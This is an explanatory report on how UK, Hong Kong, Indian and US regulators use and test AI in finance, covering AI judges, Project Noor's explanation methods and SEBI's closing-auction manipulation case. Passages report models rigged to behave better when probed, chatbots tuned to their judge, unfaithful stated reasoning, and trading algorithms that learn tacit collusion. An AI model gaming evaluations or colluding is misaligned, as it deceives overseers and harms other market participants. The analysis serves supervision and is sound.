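The arithmetic supports the FCA. A member of staff who approves 400 chatbot drafts in a seven-hour day, without breaks, has about a minute for each, which is enough to notice a rude reply but not to check a pension calculation. The firm can also learn from how often reviewers intervene. If they reject one draft in five, the chatbot isn't ready, but 5,000 approvals in a row without a change could mean either that the chatbot is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading.

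National Law Review reports that the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. According to Mondaq, the FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the expertise to challenge AI systems and the authority to step in. Firms' practices vary. One firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, while others added governance only after their systems were running. Some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a new use of AI, which left gaps in their records.

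Gaps of that kind would be a serious problem for a firm that uses an AI judge. Suppose a customer complains in March about an answer that the judge passed in November. To find out why the answer passed, the firm needs the rubric, the threshold and the version of the judge's model it was using in November. If it kept only the score, say 4 out of 5, it can't tell what that score meant at the time.

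### How common AI has become

On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The results also describe only the firms that took part, and 196 is well under 1% of the tens of thousands of firms the FCA supervises. The Paypers, writing before publication, made the much broader claim that 86% of firms now use AI.

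The more detailed findings come from the 105 respondents who completed the full survey. Of these, 84 firms (80%) had deployed AI agents. The other 91 respondents may have been quite different, so the share among all 196 could be anywhere from 43%, if none of those 91 used agents, to 86%, if every respondent that used AI also used agents. The share for the whole sector could fall outside that range.

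Most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out. In IOSCO's terms, a human is usually in control, so the 80% figure is not the share of firms that let AI make decisions. It suggests that many firms already have the technology and could give it more autonomy without buying anything new.

A survey of firms also leaves out the AI that customers use on their own. The Paypers reports that 80% of inexperienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI for help with their investments. Much of that help comes from general-purpose chatbots, which the FCA's rules do not cover when they give general information rather than a personal recommendation. The FCA has asked their providers to add clear disclaimers. According to Legal 500, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told the Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the boundary of regulation may eventually need to move, but that this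 was a question for Parliament and society. Until it does, a bank's customers can still take their questions to a chatbot the FCA does not regulate, however thoroughly the FCA tests the bank's own.

### When the system changes after the test

A bank that finishes AI Live Testing in December may be running a different version of its chatbot by February, because its supplier has updated the model or its own staff have rewritten the instructions. The test still provides evidence of how the December version handled the cases it encountered, and it shows that the bank knows how to run a test. But the bank has to assess separately whether the February version works well.

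The FCA found that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers. Some may not have known about every change, because suppliers can update a model without telling the firms that use it. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggests strengthening contracts to require suppliers to give notice of updates that could affect the firm. Notice is useful only if the firm acts on it, most obviously by running the tests again.

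How the firm repeats its tests makes a surprising difference. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers are faulty before an update and 3% afterwards. If staff mark a fresh random sample of 1,000 answers each time, they will find about 20 faults and then about 30. If the update had changed nothing, chance would still produce a rise that large about one time in fifteen. A manager who wants to keep the update could reasonably attribute the rise to chance.

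It is better to put the same 1,000 questions to both versions. Staff can then look directly at the questions that only the old version answered correctly. They may find that eight of the new faults concern pension transfers, a pattern they could not see in the overall rate. The bank should also add new questions over time, or the chatbot's developers will gradually tune it to the old ones.

An AI judge makes the monitoring cheaper, but the judge can change too. If it flagged 670 of every 10,000 answers before an update and flags 400 afterwards, the chatbot may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. The bank can check for a change in the judge by having it rescore a batch of answers that it scored before the update. Because the answers are the same, a clear shift in their scores must come from the judge. Small differences are weak evidence of a change, because a language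 model may score the same answer slightly differently the second time.

Customers and rules change as well. A chatbot that went live in a calm market may have answered few questions from people who want to sell everything, but it will get thousands on the day share prices fall by 10%. In August 2026, the FCA launched a service that gives firms' software direct access to its rulebook, according to The Paypers. A firm could use it to make sure its judge works from the current text, but someone would still have to decide whether a new rule requires a new rubric.

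Testing agents is harder, because a new tool or a higher spending limit can change what an agent does even if the model stays the same. The FCA, which is also building agents for its own supervisory work, has said that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance". It plans to develop a framework for them with industry, other regulators and AI companies, but Mondaq notes that it has given no further detail. One sensible version would tie each test result to a particular model, set of tools and spending limit, and treat it as expired when any of them changes.

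The FCA also intends to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. Suppose a payment agent passes every test in the spring, but in the autumn it tries to send a customer's rent to the wrong account and the bank's fraud controls block the payment. The customer loses nothing and may never hear about it, so they may not complain. A near-miss report could be the FCA's first sign that the agent no longer behaves as it did in the tests.

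## Project Noor: a tool for supervisors to examine a bank's model

Project Noor would give supervisors their own tool for examining the models that banks use to approve loans and flag suspected fraud. In Hong Kong, by contrast, banks run their own AI judges, and UK firms in AI Live Testing work with a tester that the FCA chose. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced Project Noor on 18 August 2025. Its partners are the HKMA, the FCA and the Saudi Central Bank.

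The project has published no results. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) lists it as ongoing. HKMA chief executive Eddie Yue has said a prototype is due early in 2027, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor*.

### What supervisors would check

The prototype should let supervisors verify a model's transparency, assess its fairness and test its robustness. The BIS gives little detail about these checks, but a refused mortgage shows what they could involve. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low. A supervisor would check transparency by finding out whether the model really refused her because of her income. It would check fairness by looking at how the model treats other applicants with similar finances. It might check robustness by raising her income by £10 and seeing whether the score jumps.

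According to the BIS Innovation Hub, financial institutions "retain responsibility for model explainability", so a bank could not answer a customer's complaint by pointing to the supervisor's tool. The HKMA's new AI guidance for banks also covers explainability, The Standard reports. The Hub adds that Noor does not aim to prescribe definitive standards. Without an agreed standard, the bank and the supervisor could explain the same refusal differently, each using a respectable method.

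It is less clear who will get the tool. The BIS describes it as a tool for supervisors, while HKMA's *Calendar of Events 2025* calls it a toolkit "for the banking sector" that would support both banks and regulators. Banks with their own copy could find a model's faults before an examination, but they could also adjust the model until the tool showed nothing unusual, much as a bank can tune a chatbot to its AI judge.

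Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, has said the central bank is also developing methods to assess the fairness, explainability and robustness of algorithms, and is testing them in discussions with industry, according to The Standard's *HSBC bets on HK beyond new AI institute* (2026).

### How explanation methods work

The BIS says Noor will use "explainable AI" techniques to show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to change. It has not named the techniques. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, describes three that such a tool could use: Shapley values, local approximations and counterfactual explanations. All three can work on models too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

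Such a tool is an AI judge only in a loose sense. Most explanation methods are statistical procedures that feed a model different inputs and analyse the outputs. They don't apply a rubric or produce a verdict, so the supervisor has to decide whether the result reveals a problem.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide a model's score among its inputs. Suppose a lending model gives applicants an approval score from 0 to 1, and one applicant has a good income and little debt. The model's score is 0.30 with neither fact, 0.50 with her income alone, 0.40 with her low debt alone and 0.70 with both. Together the two facts raise the score by 0.40, and the method divides that rise between them.

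Income's contribution depends on whether the model already has the debt figure, so the Shapley method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's contribution.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

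Separately, a good income would have added 0.20 and little debt 0.10. Together they add 0.40, and the method splits the extra 0.10 equally, so income receives 0.25 and debt 0.15.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a rule for scoring an applicant "without income", because a credit model usually can't run with that input blank. A common rule is to fill the blank with other applicants' incomes and average the resulting scores. The choice of those applicants affects the answer. For example, an income of £40,000 will probably raise the score when the comparison group is all applicants, who earn £30,000 on average, but lower it when the group is approved applicants, who earn £55,000.

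A supervisor usually cares more about how a model treats applicants in general than about one refusal. Software can show which inputs matter most overall by averaging the size of each input's Shapley value over thousands of applicants. The average has to leave out the plus and minus signs, because otherwise an input that helps half the applicants and hurts the other half would seem to have no effect.

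**Local approximations** replace the complex model with a simple one that gives similar scores for applicants close to the one being examined. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the bank's model and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that, for applicants like this one, an extra £1,000 of income adds about 0.01 to the score.

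The result depends heavily on how far the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model ignores debt until repayments exceed 40% of income and then cuts the score sharply. For an applicant at 35%, copies ranging from 33% to 37% would suggest that debt is irrelevant, while copies ranging from 25% to 45% would suggest that it matters a lot.

**Counterfactual explanations** identify the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a customer who earned £30,000 and would have received a loan if they had earned £45,000. They consider such explanations more suitable for ordinary customers than technical ones, and they give the customer something to aim for.

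But there may be several such changes. The same customer might also have received the loan with 15% less debt, and the bank chooses which explanation to send. A supervisor could use the method more aggressively by changing only the applicant's sex or age and seeing whether the decision changes. One bank in Hong Kong's sandbox did something similar when it put paired questions to its chatbot.

### What an attribution leaves open

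An attribution such as the 0.25 for income describes the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that a higher income causes people to repay their loans. Income may partly stand in for something else, such as a secure job. A model can rely heavily on such a stand-in and still predict well. But if well-paid workers later start losing their jobs, the attribution will look the same while the predictions get worse.

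An attribution also doesn't show whether a decision was lawful. Suppose a lender's model never receives the applicant's sex but lowers the score of anyone who has worked part-time. The tool would show a zero attribution for sex or not list it, but the model could still put women at a disadvantage, because more women than men work part-time. To decide whether the lender broke the law, the supervisor would need to know how large the disadvantage was, whether the lender had a good enough justification and what the country's law requires. The attribution helps the supervisor notice part-time work, which might otherwise go unquestioned among 200 inputs.

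The methods also give different results from one another, even on the simple lending model with two inputs. One could measure each input's effect by adding it to an empty application or by removing it from a complete one.

| Method | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one input to an empty application | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Remove one input from a complete application | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

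The arithmetic is correct in every row. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual rise of 0.40, which is a good reason to prefer them for dividing up a score. But someone who wants to know what would happen if the bank stopped using income should look at the last row, where the score falls by 0.30. All three methods rank income above debt here, but in a model with many inputs they can also produce different rankings.

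This gives a bank some room to choose the explanation it likes best. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They cite Bordt and colleagues, who found that after-the-fact explanations work poorly in adversarial settings, partly because they cannot supply unique, truthful reasons for a decision. An examination is at least mildly adversarial, since the bank would prefer the supervisor to find no problems.

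The best argument for Noor is that the supervisor would run the tool itself, so the bank couldn't pick the explanation method. The supervisor would still have to commit to its settings before seeing the results, or it could end up picking the explanation that best supports its suspicions.

A supervisor that runs its own tool is still not fully protected from manipulation. The altered applications that these methods create can look odd, such as one from a person who earns £15,000 and has a £2 million mortgage. A dishonest bank could build a model that recognises such applications and treats them more fairly than real ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how people can manipulate opaque models to produce misleading explanations. Such cheating is probably rare, because it would be hard to defend if an employee reported it.

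An explanation given in good faith can also be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and that small changes in the data can produce a drastically different explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, a 2025 paper, cautions that explanations may also cause harm. In an examination, the most likely harm is that the examiner will accept a plausible explanation and stop investigating.

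### Language models are harder to explain

A credit model takes perhaps 20 inputs, each with a clear meaning, and produces one number, whereas a bank's chatbot may take several hundred words and produce several hundred more. A tool can delete words from the question one at a time and record how the answer changes, but deleting "not" from "I do not want to lose money" changes what the customer is asking. Someone also has to decide which part of the answer needs explaining.

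A language model may give different answers to the same question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that the model calculates probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and a random draw then selects among the likely candidates. If deleting a word changes the answer, the supervisor has to run both versions of the question several times to find out whether the deletion caused the change.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they reply, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that this text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. A chatbot might write that it recommended a fund because of its low fees when the recommendation actually depended on the order of the funds in the prompt. A supervisor could test this by changing the order and asking again, which is more reliable than accepting the stated reason.

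Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ameisen and colleagues, who partly traced the intermediate steps between a prompt and the response from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. This reveals more about how a model works than a supervisor could learn from its answers alone, but a partial trace of one response is far from enough to assess a bank's chatbot.

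It is unclear how much of this Noor will attempt. The BIS's own examples are mortgage approvals, card limits and fraud alerts, which the older methods suit fairly well. But Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* says the aim is to better understand biases or false information generated by models in consumer banking, and false information is more of a problem with chatbots than with credit scores. It also reports that the supervisors planned to work with AI firms as well as banks, which they would need to do to examine language models in any depth.

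### What access the supervisor needs

The BIS has not published what access Noor would need to a bank's model. The main possibilities are permission to send the model queries, access to the bank's data, and a copy of the model itself, including its weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

| Access | What the supervisor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the score responds to chosen changes, and whether the same input gives the same result | Whether the test cases resemble the bank's customers |
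| Data on applications, decisions and repayments | Error rates for different groups, and which customers the training data left out | How the model would treat customers unlike those in the data |
| Model weights and code | The model's internal calculations, and whether the bank uses the same version with customers | How the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested |

A supervisor can use all three explanation methods just by querying the bank's model, though it needs realistic applications to start from. It could send the queries during an examination, or continuously if its systems were connected to the bank's. However, the bank controls the model that answers the queries and may be able to see them. Unless the supervisor compares the answers with the bank's records of real decisions, it can't be sure that they come from the model the bank uses for its customers.

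With repayment data, a supervisor can also check whether the model's scores are equally accurate for different groups. If women with a score of 0.60 repaid more often than men with the same score, the model would be underrating women, and no explanation of a single score would reveal this. If the bank does not record its customers' sex or ethnicity, the supervisor would have to obtain that information elsewhere or estimate it. The repayment data are also incomplete, because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

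With the weights and code, a supervisor can run the model on its own computers and test it as often as it likes without the bank watching. For some types of model, it can also calculate directly how a tiny change in an input affects the score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that found such methods more stable than those that rely on altered copies of an application. But they note that a language model's future behaviour is hard to assess even when its weights are public.

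A bank can give supervisors only the information it has about a model, and suppliers of commercial models may refuse to explain how their products work or how they trained them. In a 2024 UK survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. In the guidance these researchers reviewed in 2025, American regulators accepted that a bank might have to rely more on testing a bought-in model's sensitivity to changes and comparing it with alternatives. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates said that a firm must not consider a model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand it. Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude almost every commercial language model.

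### When nobody can fully explain the model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it would sometimes be a mistake for a supervisor to ban models that a bank cannot explain, because a complex model may manage risk better than a simple one. They would allow a bank to use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler alternatives and the bank adds safeguards.

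The argument depends on complex models predicting better than simple ones. The Canadian bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute argue that they may not always do so. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this view and propose that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler "challenger" models under a variety of conditions. If the complex model identifies 82 of every 100 borrowers who later default and the simple one identifies 81, the bank should probably use the simple one. If the simple one identifies only 65, a ban on the complex model would cause the bank to miss 17 more, and some of the harm would fall on customers who took on loans they couldn't repay.

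They propose safeguards that include frequent tests of whether a model gives consistent results, some of them run by outsiders, as well as continuous monitoring of its outputs, better control of data and human oversight. They also suggest using several explanation methods for complex models, because one may not be informative enough. If a bank had to report all the resulting explanations, it would be harder for it to choose the most flattering one. Many of the other safeguards resemble what the FCA's testing service encourages.

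Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are stricter about models that calculate a bank's regulatory capital, the funds it must have available to absorb losses. A bank benefits if such a model underestimates risk, because it can then hold less capital. They suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain types of risk, or setting a higher minimum for the result. If the standard formula required £100 million and the minimum were 80% of that, the bank would have to hold at least £80 million whatever its model calculated. The minimum would limit the damage from a bad model even if nobody could explain how the model worked.

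For other important uses, they propose "circuit breakers" that stop a model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. A lender that switches off its credit model still has applications to process, so it needs a replacement ready. It could use the simpler model it built for the comparison, as long as it has kept that model up to date.

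## Surveillance systems that watch algorithmic trading

Project Noor is meant to help supervisors see how a model makes its decisions. Market surveillance, which regulators began to automate much earlier, assesses only trading behaviour, whether it comes from a person or a model.

### From an order to a charge

Exchanges record the time, price, quantity and account of every order and cancellation. Software turns these records into features, numbers that describe how someone traded. Typical features are the share of orders a trader cancels, how long the orders stay open and how far their prices are from the market price. Positions in derivatives matter too, because a trader who loses money on shares may be making more on options.

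The system then calculates an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the trading was. Suppose a broker cancels an average of ₹50 million of orders in the last ten minutes of the day, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of ₹20 million. If it cancels ₹200 million one afternoon, that is 7.5 standard deviations above its average. A machine-learning model can detect an unusual combination of many such features, even if each looks ordinary alone. It could also learn from past cases of manipulation, but few have been proven.

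A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. The score measures only whether the trading was unusual, so an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as company news, a large client order or an error in the data. If the analyst finds none, investigators collect evidence that the market data do not contain, including messages, client instructions and the code of any trading algorithm. Lawyers then decide whether the evidence that the trading was unlawful is strong enough to support a charge.

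### Six days in Mumbai

India's regulator, SEBI, began using an in-house AI tool, Sudarshan, in 2021, according to Chakraborty and Bhatia. Its team of engineers and analysts has grown from about 20 people to more than 200 in five years. SEBI also compares stock tips on social media with trading activity to find "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a share they own and then sell it. Much of this account comes from unnamed people, one of whom said that early versions of Sudarshan had problems with language models generating made-up information. SEBI did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

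The Jane Street case made better surveillance more urgent. In July 2025 SEBI accused the American trading firm of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares, more than a year after it began investigating. Jane Street denies the allegations and is seeking further documents through an appeal.

SEBI moved much faster in August 2026, after suspicious trading in a new closing auction. Ordinary trading in the shares covered by the auction stops at 15:15, and the exchange calculates a reference price for each share. From 15:20 until about 15:30, traders enter orders within 3% of that price. The exchange publishes an indicative price as the orders arrive, then fills them at the single price that allows the most shares to trade. On 13 August, the closing level of the Sensex, an index of 30 large companies, would also settle that week's options.

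SEBI set out its allegations in an interim order on 19 August, before hearing from the firms (full text in Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS*, 2026). At 15:20:42, Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of JPMorgan Chase, entered buy orders in all 30 companies at about 3% above their reference prices. The indicative Sensex rose by 362 points in two seconds, and Copthall entered 99.9% of the buy orders by value in that time. It entered a larger batch at 15:24 and another at 15:26:14, which it cancelled seven seconds later.

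A Mumbai broker, Mansi Share and Stock Broking, allegedly pushed the index down instead, by entering large sell orders at low prices. It sold its put options (which gain value when the index falls) while the index was down, then cancelled nearly all the share orders within about four seconds. SEBI does not allege that the two firms worked together.

| | Copthall | Mansi |
|---|---|---|
| Main orders | Buy, in all 30 companies | Sell, mostly in eight companies |
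| Order prices | About 3% above the reference price | Up to 2.9% below it |
| Value of cancelled orders | ₹981 million | ₹1,434 million |
| Share of ordered quantity cancelled | 33% | 99% |
| Options gained from | A higher close | A temporary fall |
| Alleged gain | ₹29.6 million | ₹7.2 million |

Copthall's alleged gain of about $310,000 depends on an estimate of where the Sensex would have closed without its orders. Copthall had bought call options and sold the same number of put options at the same strike prices. Together, the options worked like a direct bet on the index, gaining ₹123,400 for every point higher it closed. The Sensex closed at 78,080. SEBI applied the day's 0.16% fall in the Nifty, another Indian share index, to the Sensex's previous close and estimated that the Sensex would otherwise have closed at 77,840. Multiplying the 240-point difference by ₹123,400 gives a gain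 of ₹29.6 million. A 50-point error in the estimate would change the alleged gain by about ₹6 million.

### How much the AI contributed

Chakraborty and Bhatia list an AI alert as one of the factors behind the case, but they do not say whether Sudarshan produced it, and they do not name their source for the six-day timeline. In its order, SEBI credits its daily surveillance of the auction and does not mention AI.

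The auction's design is another good explanation for the speed. Shetty and Chakraborty report in *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders* that the design makes manipulation easier to detect, because the regulator can concentrate on a short window and watch how each order affects the price. SEBI makes the same argument in its order. An analyst could also have seen a 362-point jump in two seconds on an ordinary chart.

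A machine-learning system would have had little history to learn from. The auction began on 3 August, so there had been at most eight earlier sessions, with at most one on a day when Sensex options expired. The system might still have helped by comparing the firms' share orders with their options, or by applying what it had learned from older forms of trading. The case is good evidence that SEBI can now act quickly, but it gives little reason to think AI is responsible.

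SEBI had allowed both firms back into the market by 9 September, according to Business Standard's *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit in index manipulation* (2026). The newspaper relied on unnamed sources in reporting that the firms had deposited the alleged gains, and the firms did not respond to its questions. SEBI only holds a claim over the deposit while it investigates, so the deposit is not a fine. The interim order also included a separate ban on closing auctions, which does not lapse automatically when a firm pays, so it is unclear whether Copthall can use the auction again. SEBI was planning a further order to confirm its position, but none is known to have followed.

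Copthall's defence is known only from press reports. Copthall was likely to argue that any breach was technical and to ask SEBI for clarification rather than appeal immediately, according to Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026). JPMorgan was also considering an internal review to look for compliance gaps, according to Business Today's *CAS case*, which cites Bloomberg.

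### Why an alert cannot prove intent

Spoofing is trying to move the price by entering orders one intends to cancel. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, because prices move or a client changes their mind. The difference is the trader's intent when entering the order, which no exchange records.

SEBI's figures show that a cancellation reveals little. Its order lists the ten traders who cancelled the largest quantities of buy orders in the auction. Copthall cancelled the most shares, but only a third of what it had ordered, while four others cancelled everything. A surveillance system that ranked the ten by the proportion of their orders cancelled would have put Copthall seventh. In the equivalent list of sellers, four traders cancelled a larger proportion than Mansi's 99%. SEBI's order takes no action against any of them, though it leaves room to pursue other suspects.

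SEBI therefore inferred intent from the size, prices and timing of the orders, combined with the cancellations and the options positions. It calls this "prima facie" intent, meaning that the evidence points that way unless the firms can rebut it. The options provide a motive because, according to SEBI, Copthall accepted a cost of about ₹5.7 million on its shares to gain ₹29.6 million on its options.

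SEBI's argument that a buyer has no economic reason to enter orders 3% above the reference price is weaker than it sounds. Everyone in the auction pays the same final price, so a high limit mainly makes an order more likely to be filled. A fund that needed to own all 30 companies by the close might enter the same orders. Business Today (2026) reports that the fund manager Deepak Shenoy questioned this part of SEBI's case but reserved judgement on the rest until the firms had presented their defence.

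Copthall, which channels investments into India for JPMorgan's global clients, bought shares worth about ₹1.9 billion in the auction. If a client had ordered those shares that morning, the purchases would look much less suspicious. The batch that Copthall cancelled after seven seconds is harder to explain. In SEBI's view, the index had already risen enough and Copthall didn't want to spend more. Alternatively, a trader might have sent the batch twice by mistake and cancelled the duplicate. An anomaly score could not help an investigator decide between these explanations, but internal messages and the logs of Copthall's trading software could.

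How much intent matters also depends on the charge. One of the Indian rules that SEBI cites prohibits "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading, and another covers transactions that a trader does not intend to carry out. A third covers any act that amounts to manipulating a benchmark price, without mentioning knowledge or intention. Lawyers could dispute what SEBI must prove under each rule, and the firms could raise their defences at the Securities Appellate Tribunal, according to Outlook Business.

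A trade can also do serious damage without anyone intending harm. The FCA fined a Citigroup entity £27.7 million for control failures that let a trader sell $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake, according to the FCA's *Renaissance at market speed*. An alert about that sale would have been useful, but an analyst would have been wrong to treat it as proof of manipulation.

Algorithms make intent harder to establish. Copthall's orders in 30 companies all had the same timestamp, which suggests that software sent them, although SEBI does not discuss this. If someone programs an algorithm to push up the index whenever the firm's options would benefit, the code is strong evidence of intent. But some algorithms learn by trial and error, and their owners may have given them only the goal of making a profit, so there may be no code, message or instruction that mentions manipulation.

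### Algorithms that learn to collude

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) uses simulations to study an extreme version of this problem, in which trading algorithms behave like a cartel without being told to.

An invented example shows why traders might want to collude. Two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Each share they buy raises the price by 1p, and both pay the final price. If they buy 400 shares each, the price rises to £108 and each makes £4 a share, or £1,600. If they buy only 300 each, the price rises to £106 and each makes £6 a share, or £1,800.

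| One trader's profit | If the other buys 300 | If the other buys 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 300 | £1,800 | £1,500 |
| Buys 400 | £2,000 | £1,600 |

Both traders earn more if they each buy 300 shares than if they each buy 400, but each can earn more by buying 400 whatever the other does. In a single round, competition should therefore lead both to buy 400. If they trade repeatedly, they could keep to 300 as long as each expects the other to retaliate if it buys more. This harms the rest of the market, because the share price stays further from what the share is worth and people who sell receive less.

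Dou, Goldstein and Ji started from a standard model of a market in which a few informed traders know more than everyone else about an asset's value. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets prices after seeing the combined orders but not who sent them. The economists replaced the informed traders with reinforcement-learning algorithms, which try different order sizes, record the profits and gradually favour the sizes that have earned the most. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

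The algorithms nevertheless learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices also reflected less of the algorithms' information about the asset. The economists found two ways this happened.

When other investors' trading added little noise to prices, the algorithms learned a form of retaliation. If the price moved unexpectedly, suggesting that a rival had traded too aggressively, they traded aggressively themselves for a while before returning to smaller orders. In the example, a trader who saw the price reach £107 instead of £106 would conclude that the other had bought 400 shares, and would do the same in the next few rounds.

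With noisier prices, this kind of retaliation stops working because a trader can't tell a rival's aggression from chance. The algorithms still held back, but this time because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an algorithm tries buying 400 shares, has a run of bad luck and records an average profit of £900. It stops buying 400, so it never discovers that the usual profit is £1,600. A run of good luck does less harm, because the algorithm keeps buying 400 until its average returns to normal. Larger orders have more variable profits, so the algorithms are more likely to abandon them after bad luck. If all the algorithms learn this way, they all become too cautious and all profit from it.

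There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply directly to real markets. The simulated algorithms are simple and learn for a very long time in a market whose rules stay the same. A real market may change before they settle into a pattern. Trading firms also test their algorithms against past data, impose limits on them and replace those that underperform. A new competitor could buy 400 shares and take some of the profit. With dozens of traders, it would also be harder to tell who had cheated.

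A firm's limits and testing protect it from losses, but collusion is profitable, so the firm has little reason to look for it. Competing firms might also use similar learning methods, which would make their algorithms more likely to learn the same caution. The simulations show that algorithms can reach a collusive result without an agreement, but not that any have done so on a real exchange.

If trading algorithms colluded by holding back their orders, an ordinary surveillance system would probably not detect it. Suppose they bought 300 shares when competing traders would have bought 400. The orders are modest and meant to be filled, and there are no messages to find. A regulator would have to know that competing traders would have bought more, and it can't observe competition that didn't happen. It could run copies of the firms' algorithms together in a simulated market to see whether they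 hold back, but it would then be testing the algorithms rather than monitoring their trades. Even if it found collusion, it might have no one to charge, because competition law generally requires an agreement between people or firms.

### What Britain plans and America already uses

*The Mills Review*, the 2026 report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, argues for looking beyond individual firms. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, expects risks to shift towards harm across the whole system as firms and consumers let AI act for them. He calls an "Agentic Supervisory Model", with AI tools that can detect such risks, "a necessity". The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that the tools could search transaction and order-book data across markets for possible abuse. The model is still a proposal, one of seven priority recommendations for the FCA's Board to consider.

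The FCA has a more specific plan for wholesale markets, where banks, funds and trading firms deal mostly with one another. In June 2026 its chief executive said it was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up monitoring (Rathi 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). According to National Law Review's summary of a later speech by Rusu, the agent would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* also describes the wider change as a plan. The FCA is not known to have put the agent into use or published any test results.

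The agent's purpose is not entirely clear. Rathi linked it to tackling market abuse, but the description of the 9,000 firms suggests that it might also check whether they report their transactions properly. These are different tasks, since a broker that reports the wrong price may have a faulty spreadsheet, while one that bought shares an hour before a takeover announcement may have had inside information. An agent could do both, but the FCA would need to test it separately on each.

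To find spoofing, the agent would need order-book data as well as transaction reports, which cover completed trades and would contain almost nothing about the sell orders that Mansi cancelled. Rathi didn't say how many of the FCA's billion rows of data a day the agent would read. If it assessed every row separately, even one false alarm per million rows would produce a thousand false alarms a day. In practice it would probably group the rows by firm or by event, which would reduce the number of alerts but might hide a pattern spread across several firms.

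A first responder could also have more or less authority over each alert. A-Team Insight describes a process in which one agent gathers the background to an alert, another assesses the risk and a third challenges the assessment. It notes that an agent that can close alerts has more authority than one that only summarises them, even if both use the same model. An analyst who reads a poor summary can still look at the trades, but if an agent closes the alert, people might never look at them again. The FCA would therefore need to check a sample of closed alerts as well as those that reached its staff.

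In the US, FINRA has been using AI for about ten years. It started with market surveillance, using open-source machine-learning software, when it moved its systems to the public cloud. It now uses AI in dozens of areas, including reviewing communications, inspecting advertising videos on firms' websites and summarising thousands of complaints. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, described this work at a conference in New York on 15 October 2026. He said that many of these uses are in production and some are experimental.

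This is more than the FCA has announced for its first responder, but it is still FINRA's description of its own work. Randich said AI was making FINRA a better regulator, but he gave no catch rate or false alarm rate and did not say which uses were still experimental. FINRA separately looks at how firms manage their own models, including whether they update them properly and whether the outputs are accurate. Those reviews could reveal a faulty trading algorithm that surveillance had missed because its orders looked normal.

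### What speed is worth

The Indian case shows why speed can matter. SEBI found that both firms had already built up positions in Sensex options expiring on 20 August. It issued its order on 19 August, in time to keep them out of the closing auction on expiry day. A year-long investigation might have produced stronger evidence, but the firms could have repeated the alleged conduct at dozens of weekly expiries in the meantime.

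Acting early also meant that SEBI barred the firms before they could respond. The ban took effect immediately, and the firms had 21 days to reply to the order. If Copthall turns out to have a good explanation, it will have lost up to three weeks of trading. That risk is easier to justify when a regulator freezes a limited sum and briefly bans one type of trading than when it shuts a firm out indefinitely.

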